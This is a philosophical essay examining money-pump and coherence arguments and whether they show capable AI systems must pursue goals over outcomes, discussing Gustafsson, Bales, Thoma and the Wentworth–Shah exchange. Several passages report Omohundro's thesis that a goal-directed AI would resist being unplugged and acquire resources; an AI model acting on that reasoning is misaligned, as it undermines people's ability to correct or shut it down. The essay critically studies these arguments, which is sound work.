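# Whether valuing a tradeable resource presupposes goals over outcomes

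## What is a money pump, and why does it appear in arguments about AI?

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together return it to its starting point with less of something it values. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational, because anyone with them would in some situation pay for something they could have kept for free. Writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to predict that capable systems will pursue goals in the world. They argue that a capable system will avoid such losses, so its preferences must have an orderly structure, and that a system with that structure will pursue goals.

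The agent in a money pump usually loses money, but the argument also works with anything else the agent can trade, such as computing power or, more loosely, time. The strength of the argument depends largely on why the agent values the resource.

### A slice of pizza and a cent

The version best known in AI circles comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017). It describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner has a dollar and is about to receive a slice of mushroom. The seller offers to switch the order to pineapple for one cent, and the diner accepts. Before the slice arrives, the seller offers to switch from pineapple to onion, and then from onion to mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts each time and is back to mushroom, with 99 cents left. If the diner's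 tastes stay the same, the seller can repeat the process, and after a hundred rounds the dollar is gone.

Each swap was an improvement by the diner's own preferences, but keeping the first slice would have been better than making all three swaps. Decision theorists call a plan like this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does strictly better. The story doesn't establish which topping anyone should like. Leaving ties aside, three toppings can be ranked consistently in six ways, and any of these rankings stops the loop. A diner who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last would pay the cent, take the onion and refuse the last swap.

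The seller succeeds partly because the diner considers each offer only as it comes. A diner who foresaw all three offers could decline one of them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs versions that also exploit agents who look ahead, under precisely stated conditions.

The idea of a money pump is older than the term, which Gustafsson dates to 1965. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes described a cynical department head who repeatedly charges a Mr. S. $25 to move him around a circle of three academic posts. They credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring the example. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have had for free.

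### Preferences, outcomes and values

In this debate, a *preference* is a standing disposition to choose one thing over another. A diner who would choose pineapple over mushroom whenever both were available prefers pineapple, even on a day when the shop has only mushroom. Davidson and colleagues favoured this definition over one that equates preferences with single choices, because single choices happen at different times. If someone stops liking pineapple halfway through the swaps, she has changed her mind, so her three choices are not evidence of circular preferences.

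A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, onion might get 3, pineapple 2 and mushroom 1. Doubling all the numbers would not change any choice. The diner in the money pump has no utility function over toppings, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, so onion's number would have to be higher than itself.

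When an agent is unsure what its action will lead to, expected utility theory has it weight each utility by a probability and add up the results. In the notation of Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual one, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. With the numbers above, a fair coin toss between onion and mushroom has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as a certain slice of pineapple. To maximise expected utility is always to choose the action for which this sum is highest.

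An *outcome*, in the narrow sense that matters most here, is the state of the world after the agent has acted, without any record of how it came about. For example, the agent might have a slice of mushroom and 99 cents. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions, including the agent's own, such as paying a cent for pineapple, accepting onion, then going back to mushroom. An agent can care about histories without being confused. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. That person keeps paying to travel in a circle and has no reason to stop. Gustafsson's "final outcome" is broader than the narrow sense. It is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which for some agents would include parts of the history.

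Suppose an agent owes a neighbour twenty dollars and wants the debt to be paid. This is a goal about an outcome, so the agent is satisfied if an aunt pays instead. Another agent with the same debt holds that it must pay its own debts. The aunt's payment is irrelevant to this agent, or even unwelcome, because it cares about what it does itself, which no description of the neighbour's bank balance captures. Both agents need twenty dollars, but only the first needs it for the sake of an outcome.

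A thing has *instrumental value* for an agent who values it for what it helps to get or do, and *final value* for an agent who values it for its own sake. Yudkowsky takes the example of Robert, a hospital administrator, from a psychology experiment, and supposes that Robert cares about saving as many lives as possible and not at all about money. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred. His budget still matters to him because wasting $10,000 could mean a hundred deaths. Lives have final value for Robert, and dollars have instrumental value.

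### From the pump to a prediction about AI

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the money pump to machines. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) imagined an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Other agents have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take money from whoever has them, so markets push participants towards consistency, much as natural selection does with competing species. Omohundro expected a machine that could rewrite itself to become more consistent than markets or natural selection would make it, because it could look for weaknesses in itself that nobody had exploited yet.

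With later additions, the argument that grew from this runs roughly as follows.

1. If an agent's preferences break the rules of expected utility theory, some series of trades that the agent would accept is certain to cost it something it values.
2. Capable AI systems will not accept such trades, because developers, competition or the systems themselves will have removed the weakness.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore obey the rules, and by a mathematical theorem any agent that obeys them acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
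4. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks its actions by the outcomes they lead to, so it will pursue goals in the world.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown, so such an agent will tend to acquire resources and protect itself.

The last step is why people concerned with AI risk took an interest. Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being unplugged because it could not win games while unplugged. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued more generally that most goals require resources such as matter, energy or computation, and that having more of these usually allows better outcomes.

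The philosopher Adam Bales examined the first three steps and rejected the argument as it stands, though he thinks weaker versions may succeed. The rules are four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Continuity requires, roughly, that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a high enough chance of A, with a small risk of C, to B. Bales points out that nobody has produced a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of something terrible, the same penny to escape a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This behaviour is odd, but the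 agent isn't guaranteed a loss because it gets something for its penny each time.

Bales is also unconvinced that capable systems would end up immune to money pumps. Company boards operate under fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, even though each member's can be perfectly orderly. Companies still use voting, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit the circle, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the danger. Removing the circle also has drawbacks. If a system with circular preferences builds a successor without them, the successor will sometimes pay for a swap that its maker considers a change for the worse. Bales's conclusion is more modest than step 2. He argues that AI systems face pressure to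 behave more like expected utility maximisers than they otherwise would, especially where exploitation is likely, and this seems to be the strongest conclusion the evidence supports.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose the function freely. It also switches between the two senses of "outcome". The theorem behind step 3 applies to anything the agent cares about, including histories, whereas goals in the world are goals over outcomes in the narrow sense.

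### Minding the loss of the cent

Step 1 assumes that the diner minds losing the cent. This assumption is easy to miss because hardly anyone would think to deny it. She ends with the slice she started with, so if she does not care about cents, the three swaps have done her no harm and the charge of irrationality fails.

Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that his example assumes an agent who prefers more money to less. For readers who ask why it matters who has the penny, he substitutes the time the diner used up moving slices around. He says an effective agent can generally convert some of its time into other things it wants. Omohundro builds the assumption into his definition of exploitation, by which an agent is exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values".

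AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is Katja Grace, gives the most explicit account. Its agent trades in a circle among apples, pears and quinces, paying a little each time. If money buys all of these fruits, losing money means losing fruit for nothing, and the agent wants the fruit "by assumption". Even then, the agent has to draw the right lesson. According to the page, it might instead infer that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good.

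In the fruit case, and in the footnote about time, the loss counts against the agent because the resource would have brought it something else it wants. If that something else is an outcome, there is a problem with the order of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to start from a bare aversion to waste and arrive at goals over outcomes, but an agent that minds losing a cent because of the fruit it would have bought already had the goal of having the fruit before anyone offered a trade. Similarly, a swindler who pumps $10,000 out of Robert harms him, and the threat of this gives him a reason to spend his budget consistently, but it could not be what made him care about saving lives. On this view, a money pump can make an agent's existing goals consistent but cannot show that an agent must have any. AI Impacts comes close to accepting this when it limits its claim about pressure towards goal-directed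 behaviour to systems with "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

The question is whether an agent can mind losing a tradeable resource without having goals over outcomes. If it cannot, money pump arguments assume what step 4 uses them to establish. The agent that believes it must pay its own debts looks like a counterexample, because it would mind losing the twenty dollars as much as anyone, and its reason is about what it must do. An opponent will answer that the agent simply wants a world in which it has paid.

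## What must an agent care about before a money pump counts against it?

If an agent believes it must pay its debts but has circular preferences over pizza toppings, a seller can use a money pump to take its twenty dollars a cent at a time, leaving it unable to pay them. Whether this shows a fault in its preferences depends on what the argument assumes about money. Accounts written for readers interested in AI tend to be imprecise about those assumptions. Gustafsson, who defends money pumps against most of their critics, states each of his premises separately, and two of them concern whatever the agent pays with.

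### Sourings

Gustafsson's basic notion is a *souring*, a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A cup of coffee for one cent is a souring of the same cup for free if the drinker cares about cents. The same cup served ten minutes later is a souring only for a drinker who minds waiting.

Money pumps use money as the payment only because it suits a story about a swindler. In a footnote, Gustafsson denies that money and rationality have any special relationship, and says that an agent who doesn't prefer having more money can freely lose it without being irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about Dutch books, the betting counterpart of money pumps. In a Dutch book, someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose. Schwarz notes that a person's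 beliefs can be perfectly rational even if she does not care about money at all.

The first of Gustafsson's two premises is *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X, written X⁻, that it likes less than X but still more than Y:

X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

The idea is that an agent with a strict preference is always willing to accept some loss to satisfy it. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, for example, should be willing to pay a cent or wait a few seconds to get coffee. The loss can be tiny, and the principle doesn't specify whether it is a loss of money, time or something else.

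The other premise is the *Principle of Unexploitability*. Suppose an agent knows in advance which offers it will face. If it walks away from all of an exploiter's offers, it gets X. Another plan would give it X⁻, a souring of X that it prefers less than X. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow that plan. In Gustafsson's short version, it is irrational to pay knowingly, "in some currency you care about", for what you could have kept for free.

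These assumptions also matter for preferences that aren't circular. Gustafsson's argument for completeness, for example, concerns someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. On his account, this differs from indifference because an indifferent person would prefer the orange if the apple's price rose by a cent, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to. His money pumps against such preferences, and those against violations of transitivity and independence, all end with the agent holding a souring (a slightly worse version) of something it could have kept.

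### Ten credits and three tasks

Suppose an AI agent has ten compute credits, which are prepaid units of processing. It can spend the day annotating images, balancing accounts or cataloguing books. It prefers annotating to balancing, balancing to cataloguing, and cataloguing to annotating. It is currently assigned to annotating, but a broker can change that.

In the usual form of the pump, the broker offers two free swaps, first annotating for cataloguing and then cataloguing for balancing, and finally charges one credit to swap balancing for annotating. An agent that considers each offer only as it comes ends up annotating with nine credits. An agent that knows the whole series can use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer back to the first. It foresees that it would pay at the last offer, so accepting the second would leave it annotating with nine credits. It would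 rather catalogue with ten, so it accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps all its credits.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed this escape by moving the payment to the start. In their version, accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. The agent can pay one credit to keep annotating.
2. If it refuses, it can swap annotating for balancing for free.
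3. If it refuses again, it can swap annotating for cataloguing for free.

If it refuses all three offers, it keeps annotating and has ten credits.

Suppose the agent prefers more credits to fewer, but would give up one credit for a task it likes better. At the third offer, it would choose cataloguing over annotating. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it cataloguing, so it would accept balancing. Refusing the first offer would then leave it balancing with ten credits. It prefers annotating with nine, so it pays. Three refusals would have left it annotating with ten credits, but the agent can foresee that it would not refuse all three.

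The loss can be larger. If the agent would always give up one more credit for the next task in the cycle, a series of nine offers built on the same pattern leads it to pay nine of its ten credits at the first offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series that costs the agent over a million dollars.

Suppose instead that the agent is indifferent to credits. It would still choose cataloguing at the third offer and balancing at the second. At the first offer it compares annotating with balancing, prefers annotating, and hands over the credit. It behaves exactly as before, but the charge of irrationality fails. Annotating with nine credits is not a souring of annotating with ten, because the agent doesn't care about the only difference between them. The Principle of Unexploitability therefore doesn't apply, since it requires an agent that prefers X to X⁻.

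The broker may still be able to exploit the agent in another way. Unidimensional Continuity implies that some souring exists, but this need not be a loss of credits. If the agent dislikes delay, the broker can make it wait a minute instead of charging a credit. The broker cannot exploit an agent that cares only about which of the three tasks it does, because no version of annotating is worse for that agent in one respect and otherwise the same. Gustafsson seems committed to calling such an agent irrational, but only for violating Unidimensional Continuity, since it never loses anything it wants.

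He does address a milder version of this problem, in which the agent prefers annotating to balancing by less than one credit's worth and credits cannot be split. The broker can then ask the agent to accept a small chance of losing a credit. The agent will not lose a credit every time, but the broker still risks nothing.

Another agent might value credits too highly to spend any on a better task. It prefers annotating to balancing when both leave it with ten credits, but prefers balancing with ten credits to annotating with fewer. It refuses the first offer, accepts balancing, and keeps its ten credits, even though its preferences over tasks are circular. Gustafsson regards this way out as trivial, and Unidimensional Continuity is meant to block it. But the principle doesn't require that the agent be willing to spend credits in particular. An agent that won't spend credits but would accept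 a minute's delay for a better task satisfies the principle, and the broker can pump it for time instead. Similarly, if an agent regards the money it owes a neighbour as untouchable, the broker cannot pump that money out of it, however much the agent cares about the money. The currency therefore has to be something that the agent would rather keep but is willing to spend.

### Is the loss only a sign of the fault?

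Some philosophers would say that these cases overemphasize the loss. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, grants that the threat of losing money is a dramatic device that indicates a fault in the preferences but is not itself the fault. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, takes this view of Dutch books. He locates the fault in valuing the same thing in two different ways at the same time, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency. A cunning bettor merely exploits it by selling the thing to the agent at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one. By analogy, the agent that is indifferent to credits could be as irrational as the one that wants them.

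If so, there should be an argument against circular preferences that involves no payment. Levy examines one that Gustafsson published in 2013. When it is applied to the three tasks, the agent chooses from all of them at once, with no trading. Whichever task it chooses, it prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what an agent prefers among three. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems to him cultured and not cowardly.

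Even if the argument without payment succeeds, it does little to help predict what AI systems will be like. The prediction relied on developers, competition or the systems themselves removing a weakness because it was costly. An agent that is indifferent to credits has no such reason to change. A developer who pays for the credits might have a reason to change the agent, but that reason comes from the developer's own preference for more credits over fewer.

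### Money, compute and time

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth requires more of a resource than Gustafsson does, because he wants to infer an agent's other preferences from its spending. He calls a suitable resource a *measuring stick* of utility. More of it must be better, other things being equal, and amounts of it must add together, as lengths do. A resource can qualify even if the agent wants it only for what it buys.

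The second condition allows us to combine several payments. Suppose the agent would pay at least one credit for each step round its circle of tasks. If *v* is the worth of a task in credits, and A, B and C stand for annotating, balancing and cataloguing, then

*v*(A) ≥ *v*(B) + 1,
*v*(B) ≥ *v*(C) + 1,
*v*(C) ≥ *v*(A) + 1.

Together these imply *v*(A) ≥ *v*(A) + 3, which is impossible. So either no consistent assignment of credit values to tasks fits the agent's spending, or more credits are not always better for the agent. The agent could still have a utility function over something else, such as its history of swaps.

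Amounts can add even if the agent does not value every credit equally. Two credits are twice as many as one even if the second is less useful to the agent. Money meets both conditions well, but compute and time meet them less well.

| Resource | Can the agent store it? | Can it hand it over? | Do amounts add? | Is more better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Compute credits | Until they expire | If the provider allows it | Yes | If there is work to run |
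| Processor hours | No | Only ahead of time, by giving up a booking | On similar machines | If there is work to run |
| Time | No | No | Durations do | Depends on how the agent can use it |

Credits are close to money, but the processing they buy is less like it. Hours when a machine sits idle overnight can't be used the next morning. Ten machines for one hour and one machine for ten hours both provide ten processor hours, but they aren't always interchangeable. A job in which each step depends on the previous one gains little from extra machines, while a job due in an hour may need all ten.

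Time is less like money. Durations can be added together, but nobody can save an hour for next week. Nobody can transfer one either, because a person who gives a friend an hour is doing an hour's work for them, which doesn't make the friend's day longer. More time is also not always better, since people welcome an extra hour before a deadline but not in a queue. For time to work as a measure, it has to mean something like free hours before a given date.

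A money pump can still waste an agent's time, because a souring, a change that makes an option slightly worse, doesn't have to involve anything that can be stored or transferred. But the swindler does not gain the time that the agent loses. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses words such as "exploited" only for dominated strategies in which the agent's loss is someone else's gain. An agent that drives in circles follows a dominated strategy even if nobody profits from it.

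Gustafsson thinks that giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a way that merely missing a better series of choices is not. Imagine an endless series of offers, each with more money than the last, where accepting every one of them leads to a loss. Even an agent with faultless preferences has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it misses something better. If missing a better option were enough to show that an agent is irrational, this agent would count as irrational too. On his view, then, a pump that only wastes time is weaker evidence of irrationality than one that takes money, unless someone gains from the delay.

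### Do the values of separate deals add up?

The calculation with *v* adds up the prices an agent would pay for three separate swaps. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the values of successive deals need not add in this way, even if the amounts of money do. Someone might pay five dollars for either of two umbrellas without being willing to pay ten dollars for both. Similarly, an agent might pay a credit for any one of the swaps without thinking all three worth three credits. After two swaps it may foresee the result of continuing and refuse the third.

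Armendt considers this an important objection to Dutch books, and one that his interpretation of them doesn't resolve, though it resolves many others. He also points out that buying an expensive thing and selling a cheap one isn't irrational if the two are different, since the buyer spends money but may gain value overall. The objection is serious because a deal made after two others may not be the same thing to the agent as that deal on its own.

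Gustafsson's answer relies on foresight. In the upfront pump, the agent knows the whole series before the first offer, pays once, and makes no other trade. It compares annotating with nine credits and balancing with ten, and never has to add the value of one deal to that of another. The same foresight that protected it in the usual pump leads it to pay in this one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the additional payments in the traditional story "superfluous". The size of the loss doesn't matter either, as Schick himself observed, because any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

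Schick also replied that an agent might prefer annotating with nine credits to balancing with ten, yet feel differently about annotating with nine when it could have kept ten. Gustafsson blocks this reply with a rule about which outcomes a rational agent may tell apart.

The point about additivity seems right for the calculation with *v*, which combines prices from separate deals. It doesn't affect the pump with a single payment. A resource therefore has to meet a weaker condition to work in the pump than to serve as a measuring stick. The agent must mind losing it but be willing to accept the loss for a better task, whether or not the values of several such losses add.

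### Why should the loss count for more than the swaps?

Katja Grace asks a different question, building on the AI Impacts point that a loss can be equivalent to a set of welcome exchanges. If the diner's lost cent is equivalent both to pizza she would like and to a series of swaps she liked, why should she change her preferences because of the first equivalence and ignore the second?

Grace shows how inconsistency can spread by describing an agent that is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. It would trade one dollar for an apple and the apple for two dollars, or make the same trades in reverse. Through such trades it can move between any two amounts of money without minding any step. If it also values a loaf of bread at two dollars, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to it. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows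 from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any valuation can justify making its preferences less orderly just as well as more orderly. She allows that the inconsistency might sometimes affect only some of an agent's preferences, and notes that people with slightly inconsistent preferences do not seem indifferent between everything.

The agent with ten credits faces the same puzzle. It prefers annotating with ten credits to annotating with nine. But it also prefers cataloguing with ten to annotating with ten, balancing with ten to cataloguing with ten, and annotating with nine to balancing with ten. The first preference counts against losing the credit, but the other three lead step by step to losing it.

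A partial answer is that the agent can conclude from the chain that losing the credit is an improvement overall only if it assumes that a series of improvements amounts to an improvement. That assumption is transitivity, which its preferences over tasks already violate. Comparing ten credits directly with nine, for the same task, needs no such assumption, so this comparison seems to better reflect what the agent wants. Grace's conclusion about apples and dollars also depends on linking comparisons, in that case indifferences. The Principle of Unexploitability treats the direct comparison as decisive, which is reasonable when the agent firmly prefers to keep the credit.

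The answer is less convincing if the agent wants credits only to move between annotating, balancing and cataloguing. More credits then just buy more trips around the same cycle, and it is hard to say why ten should be better than nine. The agent has a stable reason to mind the loss only if it wants credits for something outside the cycle, or for a reason that does not depend on what they buy.

The pump works whatever an agent's reason for preferring more credits. One agent might prefer ten credits to nine because it could use the tenth to finish a report tomorrow, and another because the credits are on loan and it believes it must give back whatever it does not need. If each would still give up a credit for a better task, each loses a credit over the broker's three offers, and both are at fault in the same way under Gustafsson's principles.

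## How is the step from valuing a resource to valuing outcomes argued?

One of the two agents that lose a credit to the broker wants to finish a report, so it plainly has a goal over an outcome. The other has borrowed its credits and believes it must return any it does not need. To show that this agent also has such goals, we would need an argument that starts only from the fact that an agent values a resource. That argument goes as follows.

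1. A money pump counts against an agent only if the agent values the resource it loses.
2. An agent that values a resource values it for its own sake, for what it helps to get or do, or both.
3. If the agent values the resource for its own sake, it has a goal about how much of it to hold, which is a goal over outcomes.
4. If the agent values the resource for what it helps to get or do, the chain of means ends in something the agent values for its own sake.
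5. Whatever the chain ends in is an outcome.
6. Therefore, a money pump counts only against agents that already have goals over outcomes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. In the case of the report, the chain is short. A credit buys processing, processing finishes the report, and the agent wants the report. Premise 5 is the contested one, because the borrower's chain seems to end in repaying what it owes, and this isn't obviously an outcome in the narrow sense of a state of the world considered apart from its history. The other premises are easier to defend, though most need some care.

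### Why the agent must value what it loses

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *There are no coherence theorems* describes an agent that follows a dominated strategy as having lost something it values, so an agent that values nothing it could lose cannot follow such a strategy. In *Advice for the Steady*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2017) argues for the stronger claim that the agent must want the lost thing independently of the preferences that the money pump exploits.

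In her example, a tenant is choosing among three apartments at the same rent.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A because B is larger and has a better view, C to B because C is larger still and closer to work, and A to C because A has the shortest commute and a better view. A rental agency lets him move from A to B and from B to C, then charges him $25 to return to A.

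Suppose we may judge the result only by the tenant's preferences among complete outcomes. Of the four options (A, A with the fee, B and C), he prefers C only to B, and A with the fee only to C. In both cases he prefers the other two options. A rule based only on this pattern cannot allow him to settle in C while forbidding him to pay for A. Yet paying $25 for an apartment he could have had for nothing looks like a mistake, and settling in C does not. Thoma concludes that paying is a mistake because it frustrates a more basic desire, in this case for money.

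Thoma's argument relies on the intuition that paying the fee is worse than settling in C. A critic could reply with an argument from Gustafsson that involves no payment and implies that any choice the tenant makes is a mistake. Thoma answers that the rule against choosing an option when a preferred one is available makes sense only for agents whose preferences allow them to follow it. She adds that the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou considers the critic's reply question-begging. This seems right if the rule is meant to help agents do well by their own preferences, because it can't help agents who are unable to follow it.

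Thoma's conclusion supports premise 1, but it also makes the pump less useful as a source of goals, because the tenant must already want money before the agency makes its first offer.

### Wanting money for its own sake

Premise 3 covers the miser. Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I, that wealth is not the highest good because it is "merely useful and for the sake of something else". John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), agrees that money starts out this way, and says it is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But he observes that people who have long associated money with the things it buys often come to want it for itself. Their desire to possess it can become stronger than their desire to use it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy decline.

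To reconcile this with his view that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, Mill said that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed this answer. Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be part of the miser's pleasant feelings. He accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends that Mill's own theory depended on.

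Premise 3 does not depend on how this dispute is settled. The miser has a goal about the contents of his chest if he wants the coins, or about his own state of mind if he wants the pleasure of owning them. Either way, he wants the world to be in a certain state and has no reason to care how it got there, so an inheritance would please him as much as a salary. Aristotle's remark is not an objection, because he was asking what is worth pursuing, while premise 3 is about what an agent does pursue.

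Premise 2 has a gap, however. Mill himself notes that people keep doing many things out of habit after they have lost the desire that led them to start. Someone who grew up poor might still refuse to pay a cent for a better slice of pizza, though she no longer wants the cent or anything it could buy. If a preference is just a standing disposition to choose, she prefers more money to less, but she does not value money in either of the ways premise 2 allows. A supporter of the argument can answer that she does not value money at all, and that a swindler who got around her habit would take nothing she cares about. This seems correct, but it means that "values" in premises 1 and 2 requires more than a disposition to keep the resource. So an observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot always tell whether it values what it keeps.

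### Where the chain of means ends

Premise 4 draws support from Aristotle, who argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". Suppose an agent wants credits for processing, processing for a report, and the report for a further contract. Each item gets its value from the next, so if no item in the series is valuable in itself, none has any value, and losing a credit ultimately doesn't matter to the agent.

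The chain might also run in a circle. A company could buy computing power to earn money and use the money to buy computing power, without wanting anything else. Aristotle's argument does not rule out this behaviour. But the company's only reason to mind losing money would be that it could buy less computing power, which it wants only as a way to get money. Premise 4 is therefore best read as a claim about when a loss matters to an agent by its own standards. Read this way, the premise is convincing, and the argument needs nothing stronger, because premise 1 concerns losses of this kind.

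The premise also allows for agents that don't know what they will want. People save for emergencies they cannot foresee, and an AI system might keep credits in reserve for whatever task comes next. In such cases the chain ends in something the agent hasn't identified yet. Different chains can also end in different things. Aristotle goes on to argue for one highest good, happiness, but premise 4 requires only that each chain end in something.

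Premise 5 is harder to accept, and Aristotle gives a reason to doubt it. At the start of the same book, he divides ends into products, such as the ship a shipbuilder makes, and activities, which have no separate product. He later concludes that the human good is an activity, living and acting well. He says that having a good character isn't enough, because a person could have one while sleeping through their whole life. So Aristotle's chain of means ends in something people do. The regress shows that there must be an end, but not what kind of thing it is.

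A similar question arises about the basic desires that Thoma describes, such as sailing the Inside Passage and having more time to practise the viola. She calls the objects of these desires states of affairs, which is natural enough, but someone who saves money to play the viola wants to do something. After she has played, the world might be the same as if she had spent the evening asleep.

But activities alone are a weak objection to premise 5, because an agent can pursue them in much the same way as outcomes. A violist who wants to play for as many hours as possible has reason to earn money, protect her hands and avoid dying young. Omohundro's chess robot likewise has reason to avoid being unplugged, whether it wants to win or just to play. If we widened "outcome" to include future activities, most of the predictions about resources and shutdown would still hold. The more serious objection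 comes from reasons for acting that don't involve bringing about as much of something as possible, such as the borrower's belief that it must return what it owes.

### The exchange between Wentworth and Shah

Wentworth and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, discussed the missing premise in the comments under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Shah had argued elsewhere that theorems about consistent preferences do not show that an AI system will pursue goals. He pointed out that for any behaviour, we can construct a utility function that gives 1 to the action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Even an agent that only twitches maximises the expected value of such a function.

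Wentworth replied that the theorems Yudkowsky had in mind establish more than this because they concern resources. As he summarises them, a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources, meaning that it could have reached the same state of the world by spending less. As with Wentworth's measuring stick, the system must want more of the resource, and we can infer its other preferences from how it spends it. A twitching robot that drains its battery for nothing would be wasting a resource, whatever utility function we invent for it. Wentworth added that the system need not want the resource for its own sake, as long as it can exchange the resource for something it wants, as with Robert's hospital budget.

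Shah agreed that the theorems have implications for how agents act once we make three assumptions, but insisted that these assumptions are additional. There must be resources, the agent must have preferences over other things that resources can affect, and it must have no preferences over how the resources are used. He complained that a talk on AI risk had made the assumption about resources without acknowledging it, which misled people into thinking that the danger followed from mathematics and a few simple axioms.

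The argument depends heavily on the condition that the agent has no preferences over how resources are used. The earlier example of the agent that believes it must pay its own debts shows why. Its aunt offers to pay the neighbour the twenty dollars, but the agent declines and pays with its own money. If we look only at whether the neighbour has the twenty dollars and how much the agent has left, the agent has wasted twenty dollars, because it could have had the same result for nothing. But the agent cares who pays, which is a preference about how money is used, and Shah's condition rules out such preferences.

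The condition therefore rules out non-outcome reasons for spending by assumption, without showing that such reasons are irrational or that capable agents would lose them. We can infer preferences over results from the agent's spending only because the condition has already excluded the alternative. Without it, the agent's payment no longer counts as waste, and we can't infer that the agent wants only the neighbour to have the money. The assumption may well be true of a particular agent. An index fund, for example, probably has no views on which of its dollars buys which share. But assuming it of every capable agent comes close to assuming premise 5, which is the claim in dispute.

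In another version of the assumption, Shah describes resources that the AI system "has no preferences over". Taken literally, this would make the pump useless, because an agent with no preferences over credits would not mind losing them. He presumably means that the agent cares about credits only for what they buy. That reading would exclude Mill's miser as well as the debtor.

Shah conceded that the claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function is misleading in isolation, and that it loses its force if we know what the agent would have done in other circumstances. He said that "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk" might be a better title for his critique. Wentworth had said that limited resources are everywhere, and that even an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food has to use them efficiently. Shah agreed that it is often obvious what counts as a resource for a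 particular system, and that the theorems then have real content, but he objected to the abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent.

Wentworth accepted that the theorems do not rule out useful AI tools that aren't expected utility maximisers. He had already listed the existence of suitable resources among the problems with the known theorems before Shah replied. He thinks there is a strong argument that agents with a large impact on the world will want resources, because resources help with so many goals. But he said this argument is not part of the theorems, and that completing it takes some "highly nontrivial steps". By the end, he thought he and Shah basically agreed.

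Their agreement leaves premise 5 without support from the theorems. Wentworth's point about exchange, that an agent can want a resource for the sake of something else, supports premise 4 but does not establish what kind of thing that must be.

### Three meanings of "presupposes"

The claim that valuing a resource presupposes goals over outcomes could mean at least three things.

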